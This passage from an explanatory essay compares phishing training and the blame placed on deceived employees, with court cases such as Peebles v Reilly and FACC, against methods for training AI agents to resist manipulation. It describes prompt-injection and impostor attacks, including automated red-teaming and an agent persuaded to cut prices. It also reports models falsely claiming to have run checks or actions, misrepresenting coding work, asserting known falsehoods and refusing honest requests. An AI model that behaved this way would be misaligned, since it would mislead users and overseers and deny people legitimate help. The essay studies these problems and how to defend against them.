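The point about reporting is the strongest of the three, since early reports can protect people who have not yet opened the email. But it is a better argument for the reporting button than for the training. Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of untrained ones reported the test email, not a significant difference. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a lesson raised later reporting by 0.8 points. In the 15-month trial, people who got a reply confirming that they had caught a malicious email later reported more. In the 2024 trial, a box of chocolates made no difference. The speed of reporting also matters. For 17 lures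 at the financial firm that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click only about half the time.

### What a failed test shows about the employee

By the end of the eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first email. Hundreds had avoided seven emails in a row before falling for the eighth. In the 15-month ETH Zurich trial, which generally used less effective lures, 32% clicked at least once and 25% took a dangerous action. Nobody knows whether every employee would eventually fall for a phishing email.

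A common mistake can still be a careless one. Most drivers break the speed limit at some point, and each of them could have slowed down. Even with the vacation email, 69% of recipients did not click, so it was possible to resist. But a single click is weak evidence that an employee is careless, because it depends so heavily on which email they got and when. An employer that disciplines someone for one click on a convincing lure is probably punishing bad luck more than negligence.

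Repeated failure is better evidence than a single failure, but of a lasting difference between people, not necessarily of a fault. Suppose every employee at UC San Diego Health had the same 12% chance of clicking on each of the eight emails, which is close to the real average. About 64% would have clicked at least once, 6% at least three times and 1% at least four times. The actual figures were 56%, 9.8% and 3.5%. Chance alone would therefore produce many people with one or two failures, but fewer with three or more than the hospital system had.

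Hydari and colleagues found the same at their university, where people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. They attribute most of this gap to stable differences between people. But four out of five people who clicked on one email did not click on the next, so a single click is a poor predictor of who will click again.

Those stable differences can also come from the job. In the 15-month trial, the people most likely to be fooled were those who used one specialised computer program all day, such as staff in the company's shops. Other employees who are often fooled may handle more email or have less time for each message. An employer can change some of these conditions, which are often outside the employee's control. Ignoring obvious warning signs in an easy lure several times, despite having time to look and a colleague to ask,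 would be much better evidence of carelessness than any figure from these trials.

After running a few phishing tests, an employer knows that some of its staff will click on a convincing email, whatever training they have had. If one stolen password is still enough to open its payroll system, when a security key could have made that password useless, the employer is more to blame than the person who clicked.

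## Training models to resist manipulation

A model can't skip its training as an employee might, because developers directly change the numerical weights that produce its behavior. They mostly combine two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely.

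### Ranking instructions by source

Training against prompt injection often relies on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by where it comes from. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first attempt to train a model to follow one was in 2024. OpenAI researchers generated conversations in which instructions from three levels conflicted. They trained GPT-3.5 on these conversations, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning based on people's preferences.

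*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's later version, which ranks the system's instructions first, followed by the deployer's, the user's and finally whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Labels mark the source of each piece of text, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict.

Conflicts of this kind are useful for training because a program can often grade the model's response. Each conversation in OpenAI's training set *IH-Challenge* (2026) contains a high-ranking instruction and an empty slot in a lower-ranking message, where an attacker writes text meant to make the model break that instruction. In an expanded version, one instruction is never to reveal a PIN, and the program checks whether the PIN appears in the answer. The grading isn't perfect. When one system prompt banned symbols and pictograms,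 an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the trained ranking of instructions brittle, because a model can still give more weight to a user's request than to the system prompt it contradicts. That judgement is based on evaluations from 2024 and 2025, so it may not apply to the newest models.

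Training a model to rank instructions, even perfectly, doesn't help when an email only states a false fact. A forged invoice approval, for example, doesn't conflict with any instruction.

### Training against an automated attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. Wallace and colleagues blame part of the problem on training with small, fixed collections of attacks. A model learns the patterns in the collection but remains vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models.

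Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or reading email, and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and may rewrite one search result, email or set of unprotected files that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the responses. Once it submits a final version, the software discards the test runs, inserts the attack into the task and lets the defender continue.

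GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. Training then updates both models before the next round. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red moved from crude orders to more elaborate attacks, including text that imitated the defender's reasoning. The researchers used many defenders because, with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

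OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, the researchers also tested it on attacks and tasks they had kept out of training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld entire sets of tasks, including every coding task in which the model worked as an agent. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, though grading errors account for some of the failures. The training helped against unfamiliar attacks, but many still worked.

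In another test, GPT-Red could practise its attacks on GPT-5.6 itself, with no safeguards outside the model, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is an improvement on the defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025. But GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never looked for. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages, such as those of a patient impostor.

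### Accepting sound corrections

A model could learn to resist manipulation by never changing its answer, even when it is wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured this danger using questions with right answers. In some tests the model began with the right answer and another party argued for a wrong one, and in others the reverse.

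Training a model only to resist persuasion made it better at keeping right answers but left it unable to accept corrections. Training it only to accept persuasion generally had the opposite effect. Models trained to do both did best overall. For the two Llama models in the study, this balanced training even beat resistance-only training at keeping right answers and acceptance-only training at accepting corrections, so improving one skill doesn't always mean sacrificing the other.

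Balanced training also helped when models worked together. The researchers paired a strong Llama model with a weaker one and let them discuss the questions. Under one-sided training, the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first, but with balanced training, the pair did well in either order.

These researchers had an answer key, so they could reward a model for changing its answer at the right times. An email assistant has no such key when someone writes that a supplier has changed its bank account. To train a model for that job, developers need a setting where they know the truth and the model can find it out.

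### Rewarding an agent for checking

SEA, the simulated world of apps and impostors, provides such a setting. In November 2026, He and colleagues used it for a training method called META-SEA. GPT-5.4 invents scams and tries them on Qwen3-8B, the small model that had done worst on the benchmark. After each conversation, GPT-5.4 revises the scam and adds to its written notes about what worked. Reinforcement learning updates Qwen3-8B's weights, while GPT-5.4's stay fixed.

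The agent receives a reward for each turn of the conversation, in addition to one at the end. The reward for turn t is

r_t = Σ r_tool(a_i) + r_resist

where the sum runs over the agent's tool calls in that turn. Calling a relative or searching for a hospital's records earns points. Sending money, opening stored passwords or submitting a form costs points, with larger penalties for more serious actions. The second term is a bonus for resisting pressure. At the end, the agent gains 1 point if the attack has failed and loses 0.5 if it has succeeded.

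The training also includes two honest conversations for every three attacks, and the agent earns a reward for carrying out legitimate requests correctly. Otherwise, it could do well by refusing everyone. The scams began as 48 tasks written by GPT-5.4, and the researchers kept the benchmark's 320 tasks out of training.

To see how much the method itself contributed, He and colleagues compared it with two simpler ones. In the first, another model searched for a better system prompt without changing Qwen3-8B's weights. The second was supervised training with the same tasks and scores, in which the agent learned to imitate only its own responses that had earned positive scores. The table gives results on the Chinese tasks, and its last two columns cover attacks without prompt injection.

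| Version of Qwen3-8B | Attack success, deception alone | Attack success, with prompt injection | Claims checked | False claims of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% | 120 |
| Improved system prompt | 73.8% | 80.0% | 18.2% | 238 |
| Supervised training | 56.3% | 65.5% | 21.5% | 89 |
| META-SEA | 38.8% | 51.3% | 24.7% | 37 |

Supervised training achieved 28 of META-SEA's 45.5-point reduction in successful deceptions, so imitating good responses may account for more than half of the benefit. A likely reason for the rest is that reinforcement learning also penalises bad moves, which the supervised version ignored. Results were similar in English, where the success rate fell from 90.0% to 41.3% for deception alone and from 94.4% to 53.1% for deception with injection.

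After training, the small model was about as hard to deceive as Claude Opus 4.6, but much easier to deceive than GPT-6. It still completed 87.5% of honest Chinese requests, nearly always after checking first, and refused only 5%. The original model had completed all of them but checked first only one time in eight. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

Smaller experiments on 40 tasks suggest which parts of the method mattered. When the researchers rewarded only the outcome of each conversation, the share of claims the agent checked fell from 25.2% to 14.2%. The attack success rate was 62.5% instead of 40.0% when neither the scams nor the attacker's notes improved during training, and 52.5% when the agent trained against a weaker attacker.

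GPT-5.4 played the impostor in both training and testing, and both used the same apps. So the agent may have learned to recognise GPT-5.4's style as well as deception in general. Nobody has tested the agent against human fraudsters or a different attacking model.

This kind of training may also fail to fix some of the remaining failures. In SEA's hardest tasks, accomplices confirm the lie, just as real relatives confirm the truth in the honest tasks. An agent that has learned to pay once its checks succeed will pay in both cases unless something else looks wrong, such as unusual urgency or a suspicious link. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example shows the same problem.

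### What developers report about their newest models

Developers attack their own models in tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether safeguards outside the model, such as filters, are switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives an in-house result and one from Gray Swan. TechRepublic reports the corresponding in-house figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6. All the results in the table are for indirect prompt injection.

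| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
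| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Operating a computer | At least one success in 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards on | Operating a computer | At least one success in 200 | 57.1% |

From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own test but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. Part of this difference arises because Gray Swan's figures count 15 attempts together. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, which is still only about three and a half times lower. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, so the smaller improvement is probably a better guide to how much Astra's resistance to other attackers improved.

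Gray Swan's test isn't fully adaptive either. Its attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them had not practised on Astra. Gray Swan's attackers had a 2.0% success rate in 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, released in July, which is lower than the 8.5% for Astra, but the comparison would be fair only if the attacks and safeguards were the same.

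Agents look much more vulnerable in conversations with an impostor. When He and colleagues added injected orders to the impostor's messages, the attack success rate against GPT-6 on the Chinese tasks rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. OpenAI's indirect tests mostly put malicious instructions in material the agent fetches, while SEA's attacker poses as a relative and keeps talking. A company whose agent answers strangers' messages should pay more attention to the SEA result, even though the impostor was simulated.

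OpenAI also tested whether Astra would take instructions from other agents. An agent with an ordinary browsing task came across a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of cases and Astra in none. The designers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior, so Sol's rate overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. Astra still read or used the board in 27% of cases, so avoidance alone doesn't explain its result.

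Another set of tests compares training with a rule the deployer can add, which tells agents when to ask the user for approval. The agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without the rule, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and Astra in 6.8%. With it, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. Astra's training had already achieved most of what the rule could, as one would expect if persuadability were a training target. But these tests mainly measured misunderstanding, and the rule might help more against a skilled liar.

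### What resistance costs

GPT-5.4 resisted many of SEA's attacks partly by refusing honest people too, and developers' reports describe similar tradeoffs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On cybersecurity-related coding tasks, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra became safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable. Both companies tested how models handle requests that are harmful in themselves, which are easier to judge than whether a sender is lying.

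It is harder to notice when an agent wrongly rejects a correction than when it refuses a task. A user whose agent refuses to pay a bill will probably complain. If the agent ignores a true message that a flight has been rescheduled, the user may blame the airline or the agent's carelessness, and nobody will connect the mistake with security training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' test would reveal this problem only if a developer ran it on realistic messages as well as quiz questions.

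False claims of having checked are another possible side effect. In SEA, searching for a better system prompt almost doubled Qwen3-8B's false claims, from 120 to 238, although it also made the model check more. META-SEA reduced them to 37 without scoring them, probably because the agent earned points for actual tool calls, so just saying it had called the police earned it no points for checking. When the researchers scored only the outcome, false claims rose from 35 to 63 on the smaller set of tasks, which supports this explanation.

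Agents also make false reports when nobody is attacking them. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. The misrepresentations included false claims to have completed actions or verified work. Astra's developers seem to have reduced this problem while making the model more resistant to prompt injection, so greater resistance need not bring more false reports.

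One drawback of ranking instructions by source is that it strengthens the deployer's position even when the deployer is dishonest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and more often follows instructions in system prompts to assert things it knows to be false. Anthropic does not attribute this to training against injection. But a model that resisted every outsider and repeated any lie its deployer wrote would protect the deployer better than the user.

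### Retraining every copy

A developer can retrain a model once and give the result to every customer, while employers have to teach each employee separately and start again when someone leaves. Training can also have a much larger effect on a model. In the biggest employee trial, at UC San Diego Health, training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, while META-SEA lowered Qwen3-8B's failure rate by more than 45 percentage points. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, and the model had far more room to improve. Still, a developer can make a model practise thousands of times on its own mistakes, which no employer could ask of its staff.

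Reporting an attack on an AI agent can also protect more people than reporting a phishing email, which lets a security team warn colleagues at the same company. OpenAI uses automated attacks to find weaknesses in its browser agent and patch them before criminals use them, and each patch can protect users who have never heard of the attack. Until the patch arrives, however, those users all share the weakness. After Radware reported the employee-data flaw, OpenAI took more than six weeks to patch it.

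An attack that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on the others. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then approached the real one, posing as a trusted administrator. It persuaded the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. However, copies in different companies differ in their system prompts, tools and permissions, so success against one doesn't guarantee success against all.

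Different models share fewer weaknesses than copies of the same model. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each on the other eight, and the attacks did not always work. A bank that used two unrelated models would be less likely to have both manipulated by the same message, though it would have to defend against attacks on either one. An office with a hundred employees has some of this variety at no extra cost, since people differ in what fools them.

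Retraining protects only the copies that receive it. Attacks that GPT-Red found during its training worked up to nearly twice as often on some earlier GPT-5 models. A deployer that stays on an old version, perhaps because its software depends on it, keeps weaknesses the developer has since fixed. This is more likely with models whose weights can be downloaded, such as Qwen3-8B, because the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have.

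A developer that releases a weaker model may pass the weakness to every customer who accepts the update, whereas an employer whose phishing course goes badly has only one workforce to retrain. On the 40-task test, META-SEA's agent performed best after five rounds of training. By the seventh, it checked 20.4% of claims, down from 25.2%, and the attack success rate had risen from 40% to 45%. That rise is only two conversations, so it may be chance, but the researchers could catch it because they tested each version.

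## How employers treated staff who were deceived

When someone deceives an AI model, its developer can retrain it. An employer can retrain an employee who falls for a fraud, but can also discipline, dismiss or sue them. Punishing or suing the employee makes sense only if they were at fault, and security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how often that is true.

### The weakest link

Bruce Schneier wrote in *Secrets and Lies* (2000) that people are often the weakest link in security, and the phrase became common. It suggests that good technology would keep attackers out if careless people didn't let them in, which makes stricter rules and more discipline seem the obvious remedy.

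*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) had already challenged this view. Adams and Sasse wrote that many security departments treated users as a risk to control and thought most of them were careless and unmotivated. The rising cost of password resets at the telecoms company BT prompted the study, according to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the history of the field. BT's staff couldn't cope with the work that the password policies created, so they got around the policies.

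Adams and Sasse agreed that users compromised security, sometimes knowingly. But they often did so because of how the company had set up its security and what nobody had explained to them. Sasse, Weirich and Brostoff (2001), in *Transforming the “weakest link”*, concluded that blaming users does not make a system more secure, and that designers have to deal with the causes of the behaviour.

These studies concerned passwords, but the argument also applies to deception. If a company's IT staff regularly phone employees and ask for their passwords, an employee who gives a password to a fraudster posing as IT has done what the company taught everyone to do. Bad design often explains insecure behaviour, but sometimes the design is reasonable and someone ignores it.

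### Honest error, risky behaviour and recklessness

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine also had to separate those cases, because they needed pilots and nurses to report their own mistakes. The psychologist James Reason used the term "just culture" for a workplace where people can report errors without fear but know that their employer will still punish some conduct. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, divided conduct into three kinds. An honest error is an unintended slip or misjudgement, and the employer should support the person and fix whatever made it likely. Risky behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or thinks justified, often because everyone takes it. The employer should coach the person and remove the reasons for taking the shortcut. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and only this deserves punishment.

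Under the test, two employees who click the same link for the same reason should get the same treatment, even if one click costs nothing and the other costs millions.

Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which the employer asks whether a colleague with the same training and experience might well have done the same in that situation. The answer would often have been yes for the most convincing lures at UC San Diego Health.

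Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objects that someone has to decide which of these categories conduct belongs in. The person who draws the line between a shortcut and recklessness is usually a manager who already knows the outcome. Dekker would rather ask who was harmed, what they need and who should provide it. His objection is strongest when the manager helped create the conditions for the mistake, as happened at a publisher in Glasgow.

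### The credit controller who was holding the fort

Patricia Reilly was a credit controller at Peebles Media Group, where she mainly chased customers who owed money. In October 2015 her managing director, Yvonne Bremner, went on holiday, and her line manager, whom the court called CC, was due to leave the next day. That Friday, Reilly received emails in Bremner's name asking for a quick payment of £24,800 to a consultancy. CC made the payment in about two minutes, clicking past a fraud warning on the bank's website.

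By Monday Reilly was alone, and she received another email requesting £75,200. To pay it, she used CC's login, and CC confirmed the PIN by text. Reilly clicked past the warning as well, although it described fake emails from company directors. The bank's relationship manager told her she wasn't authorised to make payments but did not tell her to stop. On Tuesday she sent a further £93,250 to two more companies. The bank's fraud team found this suspicious and phoned the office, but the bank released the money after Reilly confirmed she had made the payments.

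The total came to £193,250, of which the bank recovered about £85,000. Peebles dismissed Reilly, demoted CC and sued Reilly for the remaining £107,984. Bremner, whose name the fraudster had used, chaired a disciplinary hearing.

Lord Summers (2019), in *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, accepted that employees owe their employer reasonable skill and care, and that an employer could in principle recover its loss from a very careless employee. But he ruled for Reilly. CC was responsible for the first payment, and for the second, Reilly could to some extent follow the example of a superior who had ignored the same warning. Summers also doubted that reading the warning would have helped, because both people she might have asked were away and Bremner hadn't replied to a voicemail Reilly had left on Friday.

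That last point is debatable. The voicemail mentioned a payment but not the emails, and Summers himself thought Bremner would have discovered the fraud if it had mentioned them. A second call asking whether the emails were genuine might well have saved most of the money.

Reilly also came closer to losing than the result suggests. To fund Tuesday's payments, she moved money between two company accounts unasked, which Summers found breached her contract. He didn't hold her liable because he didn't consider the loss a natural consequence of the transfer. He also reasoned that if she had sought permission, she would have done so by email, and the fraudster would have given it. If he had decided those points differently, her share would have been £73,550, which is Tuesday's £93,250 minus the £19,700 recovered from it.

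Supervision mattered much more to this result than training did. Bremner had extended Reilly's duties after CC had a stroke, but nobody wrote down what she could and couldn't do. Then both people who normally handled payments went away at the same time. Reilly argued that the company should have trained her to recognise fraud. Summers had too little evidence to say whether training against this new kind of fraud existed. He thought Bremner and CC would have needed it, rather than Reilly, because they were expected to make payments.

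The company's appeal failed in May 2021. Lindsays' *Whaling fraud*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Reilly may have made mistakes but had not fallen short of reasonable care. Casemine's *Reclaiming Motion Against Employee Negligence in Fraudulent Transactions* gives a different account, saying that the appeal judges thought the evidence as a whole could point to negligence but still refused the appeal.

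Under the just-culture test, clicking past the warning looks like risky behaviour that Reilly had picked up from her manager three days earlier, but Peebles treated it as much worse. Reilly told the BBC that she had been unable to earn a living for four years and had feared losing her home (*Employee who fell for £200k email scam*). Such lawsuits are rare, and SCL's *Employees’ Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) calls hers the first reported UK case about an employee's contractual duty of care over phishing emails.

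### The two-person rule at FACC

FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost far more despite its written rules and trained staff. On 22 December 2015, a team leader in its accounts department received an email in the name of the chief executive, Walter Stephan. The sender described a secret takeover, praised her discretion and told her not to phone Stephan or speak to him about it in person. A man who called himself Professor Nürnberger phoned the same day. Over the course of 92 emails, the fraudsters persuaded her to transfer about €54 million.

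According to Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2021), FACC had trained all its staff in IT security before the fraud. A few weeks before it, the company had also told them to check whether the name on an email matched the address behind it. The team leader did check, but the addresses behind Stephan's name seemed to belong to Austria's financial regulator. The fraudsters talked her out of her doubts, and the money was lost. An outside firm had also tested staff with social engineering in 2013 and 2014 and found weaknesses, and FACC responded with an article in the staff magazine.

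Every transfer needed codes from two bank cards, which two employees were supposed to keep apart. But the team leader kept all the cards in one folder, with the PINs written beside them, and made transfers by herself. The head of accounting knew this, but the three managing directors did not. There was no limit on the size of a transfer.

FACC removed its finance chief, Minfen Gu, in February 2016 and announced at the same time that it was reorganising the finance department (FACC, 2016). In May its supervisory board dismissed Stephan, who had "severely violated his duties", according to FACC's *DI Walter Stephan (CEO) was revoked from the management board* (2016). Murphy reported in *FACC sues former CEO, CFO for $11mln over cyber fraud failings* that the company then sued both for €10 million, alleging that they had failed to set up adequate controls. It later tried to raise the claim against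 Stephan to €41.9 million.

Two lower courts ruled for Stephan, and in August 2021 the Oberster Gerichtshof let their decision stand. Under Austrian law, a managing director is liable for his own breach of duty, not simply because an employee made a mistake or the company lost money. Stephan did not run the finance department. Gu had told him that the two-person rule was working, and he had no reason to doubt it. The court also accepted that this elaborate kind of fraud was not yet well known in German-speaking countries, and said that controls alone can't stop a fraud designed to persuade staff to bypass them.

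It contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which an accountant had stolen from her employer. That company's director had to pay damages because he knew that she was making transfers without a second person, had received serious complaints about her work and had left her unsupervised. The second signature was missing in both cases, but only the director in the earlier case knew.

Gu's position differed because she was in charge of finance. Reuters reported in 2019, in *Austrian court rejects FACC lawsuit against ex-CEO in cyber fraud case*, that a court had already dismissed the claim against her, but the supreme court noted in 2021 that a claim was pending abroad. In *Directors' liability on the occasion of Fake President Fraud*, Cerha Hempel expected the foreign court to ask whether her controls had been sufficient by the standards of the time.

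A supervisory board may reasonably want a new chief executive after losing €54 million. But the courts' findings are hard to reconcile with the board's announcement that Stephan had seriously breached his duties. The head of accounting knew about the folder and had rated the risk in the payment process at the lowest of five levels, so by the just-culture test he seems more open to criticism than Stephan.

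### The help desk that Clorox blames

Reilly had little to do with payments, but checking who is calling is central to a help desk's work. In August 2023 hackers got into the network of Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products. Clorox sued its IT contractor, Cognizant, in a California court in July 2025 for $380 million and punitive damages. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the complaint, which alleges that the criminal "just called the Cognizant Service Desk" and asked for credentials.

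Clorox alleges that a caller twice posed as the same employee, and that on the second call Cognizant's help desk reset a password without challenging him (Business Today, *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M over alleged password reset*, 2025). More than $49 million of the claim is for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is for sales Clorox lost when it could not ship its products.

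According to Cyber Daily, Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own "inept" security system was to blame. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue. The ruling did not decide whether Clorox's account is true.

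Even if the account is true, the allegations don't establish how much to blame the person who answered the phone. That worker might have been reckless if they ignored a clear procedure that colleagues followed. If the whole desk routinely skipped the check to keep calls short, managers either tolerated the shortcut or failed to notice it. Clorox sued the contractor and not the individual workers, which fits the second possibility better, though it also makes financial sense because no help-desk worker could pay $380 million.

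### Punishing people who fail a test

Employers who run simulated phishing tests must also decide how to treat staff who are deceived, even though no harm has been done. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers not to punish staff who fall for phishing, because people who fear reprisals will report their mistakes late or not at all. Employers would then lose useful warnings, since employees' reports exposed many real phishing campaigns in the 15-month ETH Zurich trial.

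The case for sanctions is stronger than this advice implies. Most people resist even a very convincing lure, and in the six-week Swiss trial the threat of compulsory training reduced clicks more than a lesson did. Colleagues can also fairly complain if someone repeatedly ignores a clear rule without consequences. Some jobs give people so much access that an employer can't wait for a real loss before acting.

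The threat in that trial was mild, and none of the large trials randomly assigned a penalty such as lost pay or dismissal. So nobody has measured how many clicks a serious penalty would prevent, or how many reports it would suppress. Both effects matter. Suppose ten employees give their password to a fraudster and six of them quickly tell the security team, which leaves four stolen passwords the team doesn't know about. If a threat of dismissal cut the number of victims to eight but only two of them dared to report it, the click rate would improve, but the number of unreported stolen passwords would rise to six.

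An employer can avoid some of this by punishing only conduct that people choose, such as sharing a banking PIN against a clear rule or hiding a mistake. People don't choose to be fooled, so a threat can help only indirectly, by making them slower and more careful. If someone repeatedly fails tests, taking away their power to make payments on their own would protect the company better than a reprimand, without calling anyone negligent.

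### Whom people blame when AI makes a mistake

Observers may not divide blame between people and machines as evenly as these principles require. In experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes of cars that a person and a computer controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the computer less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore pay too little attention to faults in the car.

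In a study of bail decisions by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021), participants blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one for the same task, but thought the human had a stronger duty to answer for it and to do better. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system, who takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent.

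None of this work concerned an agent that a third party had deceived, and no published experiment appears to ask people to divide blame for such a case between developer, deployer and user. The car experiments suggest that if a user approves a payment that an agent has wrongly proposed, so that both have made an error, observers might blame the user more than the facts warrant. That is only a guess, because observers could put most of the blame on the fraudster.

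### Which reasons apply to an agent

Much of the case for sparing Reilly rests on the harm dismissal does to a person. An agent has no wages or home to lose, and a company can switch one off after a single mistake without having to prove negligence. The company also can't deter an agent the way the threat of dismissal deters a person from sharing a PIN. Penalties in reinforcement learning work by changing the model, so they are less like punishment than like the coaching Marx recommends for shortcuts.

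The argument about reporting also applies, at least in part, to AI agents. False claims rose when META-SEA's researchers scored only outcomes. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a developer who penalises bad outcomes may get less honest reports along with fewer failures. A manager also has a reason to keep quiet if she expects to lose her job because the assistant she set up paid a fraudster.

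Adams and Sasse's argument applies to agents almost unchanged. FACC's team leader could send any amount to any account without anyone else's approval. A company that gives an agent the same power and then blames it for being gullible has repeated FACC's arrangement, except that nobody can claim they didn't know one party could make payments alone.

Reason's substitution test also works for agents, and a company can actually run it by putting another model in the same situation. SEA's comparison of models facing the same impostors was a test of this kind. If most available models would have fallen for a message, the choice of model was probably not the problem. If most would have resisted it, the company has to explain why it chose this model, and the developer may have to explain how it trained the model.

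The user is a person, so the reasons for sparing staff apply in full, and often more strongly than they did to Reilly. She read the fraudster's emails and queried one that gave the amount in dollars. The employee in Radware's test of ChatGPT had no chance to do either. A user who clicks "approve" on a fraudulent payment is more like Reilly when she clicked past the bank's warning. How much that click counts against the user should depend on whether the screen showed enough to spot the fraud, and on how many harmless requests they had already approved that day.

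Some users would fail the test. A user has ignored a serious risk if they knew that an agent pays strangers on request but still turned off the approval step and connected it to their employer's bank account, whatever lie the fraudster later tells. An employee who set the agent up that way on a manager's instructions would pass, and the employer should look first at the manager's conduct.

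## Controls that limit the damage when a person or an agent is deceived

FACC's team leader could move €54 million because she held both bank cards and no limit applied to any transfer. Another employee might have seen through the fraud, but a working second approval or a low limit would have reduced the loss no matter who held the job. Employers have used such controls for decades, and a deployer can build most of them around an agent.

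### Controls around staff

Calling back means phoning the supposed sender of a request, on a number the company already had, before paying or handing over access. It works when the attacker controls the message but not the phone line. FACC's fraudsters seem to have understood this, since they told the team leader not to phone the chief executive. It also matters who gets the call. Peebles Media Group's bank phoned Patricia Reilly, who had been deceived. A call to the managing director would probably have ended the fraud. These cases support calling back, but they don't show how much fraud the practice prevents.

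Two-person approval forces the attacker to deceive two people. If each would approve 10% of forged requests, and they judge independently, 1% get past both. But the second person may trust the first, or look only at the same forged email, and then the second approval adds little.

Limits on payments and refunds don't depend on anyone's judgement. If a clerk can refund at most $200, a lie costs at most $200 each time it works. Least privilege applies the same idea to access, so each person gets only the access their job requires. Reilly's job did not include making payments, but her manager's login let her make them.

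The best evidence concerns security keys, small devices that staff plug into a computer and touch when they log in. A key creates a separate secret for each website. At login, the browser gives the key the site's real address, and the key's response is valid only for that address. So even an employee who fully trusts a fake site can't log the attacker in to the real one. A one-time code from a phone offers less protection, because a person can read it and type it into the fake site.

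Google replaced one-time codes with compulsory security keys in early 2017. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since then, among more than 85,000 employees. Google gave no figure for earlier takeovers, so its own statement doesn't show how much they fell. More than half of UC San Diego Health's staff clicked on a simulated phishing link within eight months, so plenty of Google's employees probably clicked on real ones. The keys would have protected their accounts anyway, but would not have helped FACC, whose team leader sent the money through the company's real bank.

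### An agent as a customer-service worker

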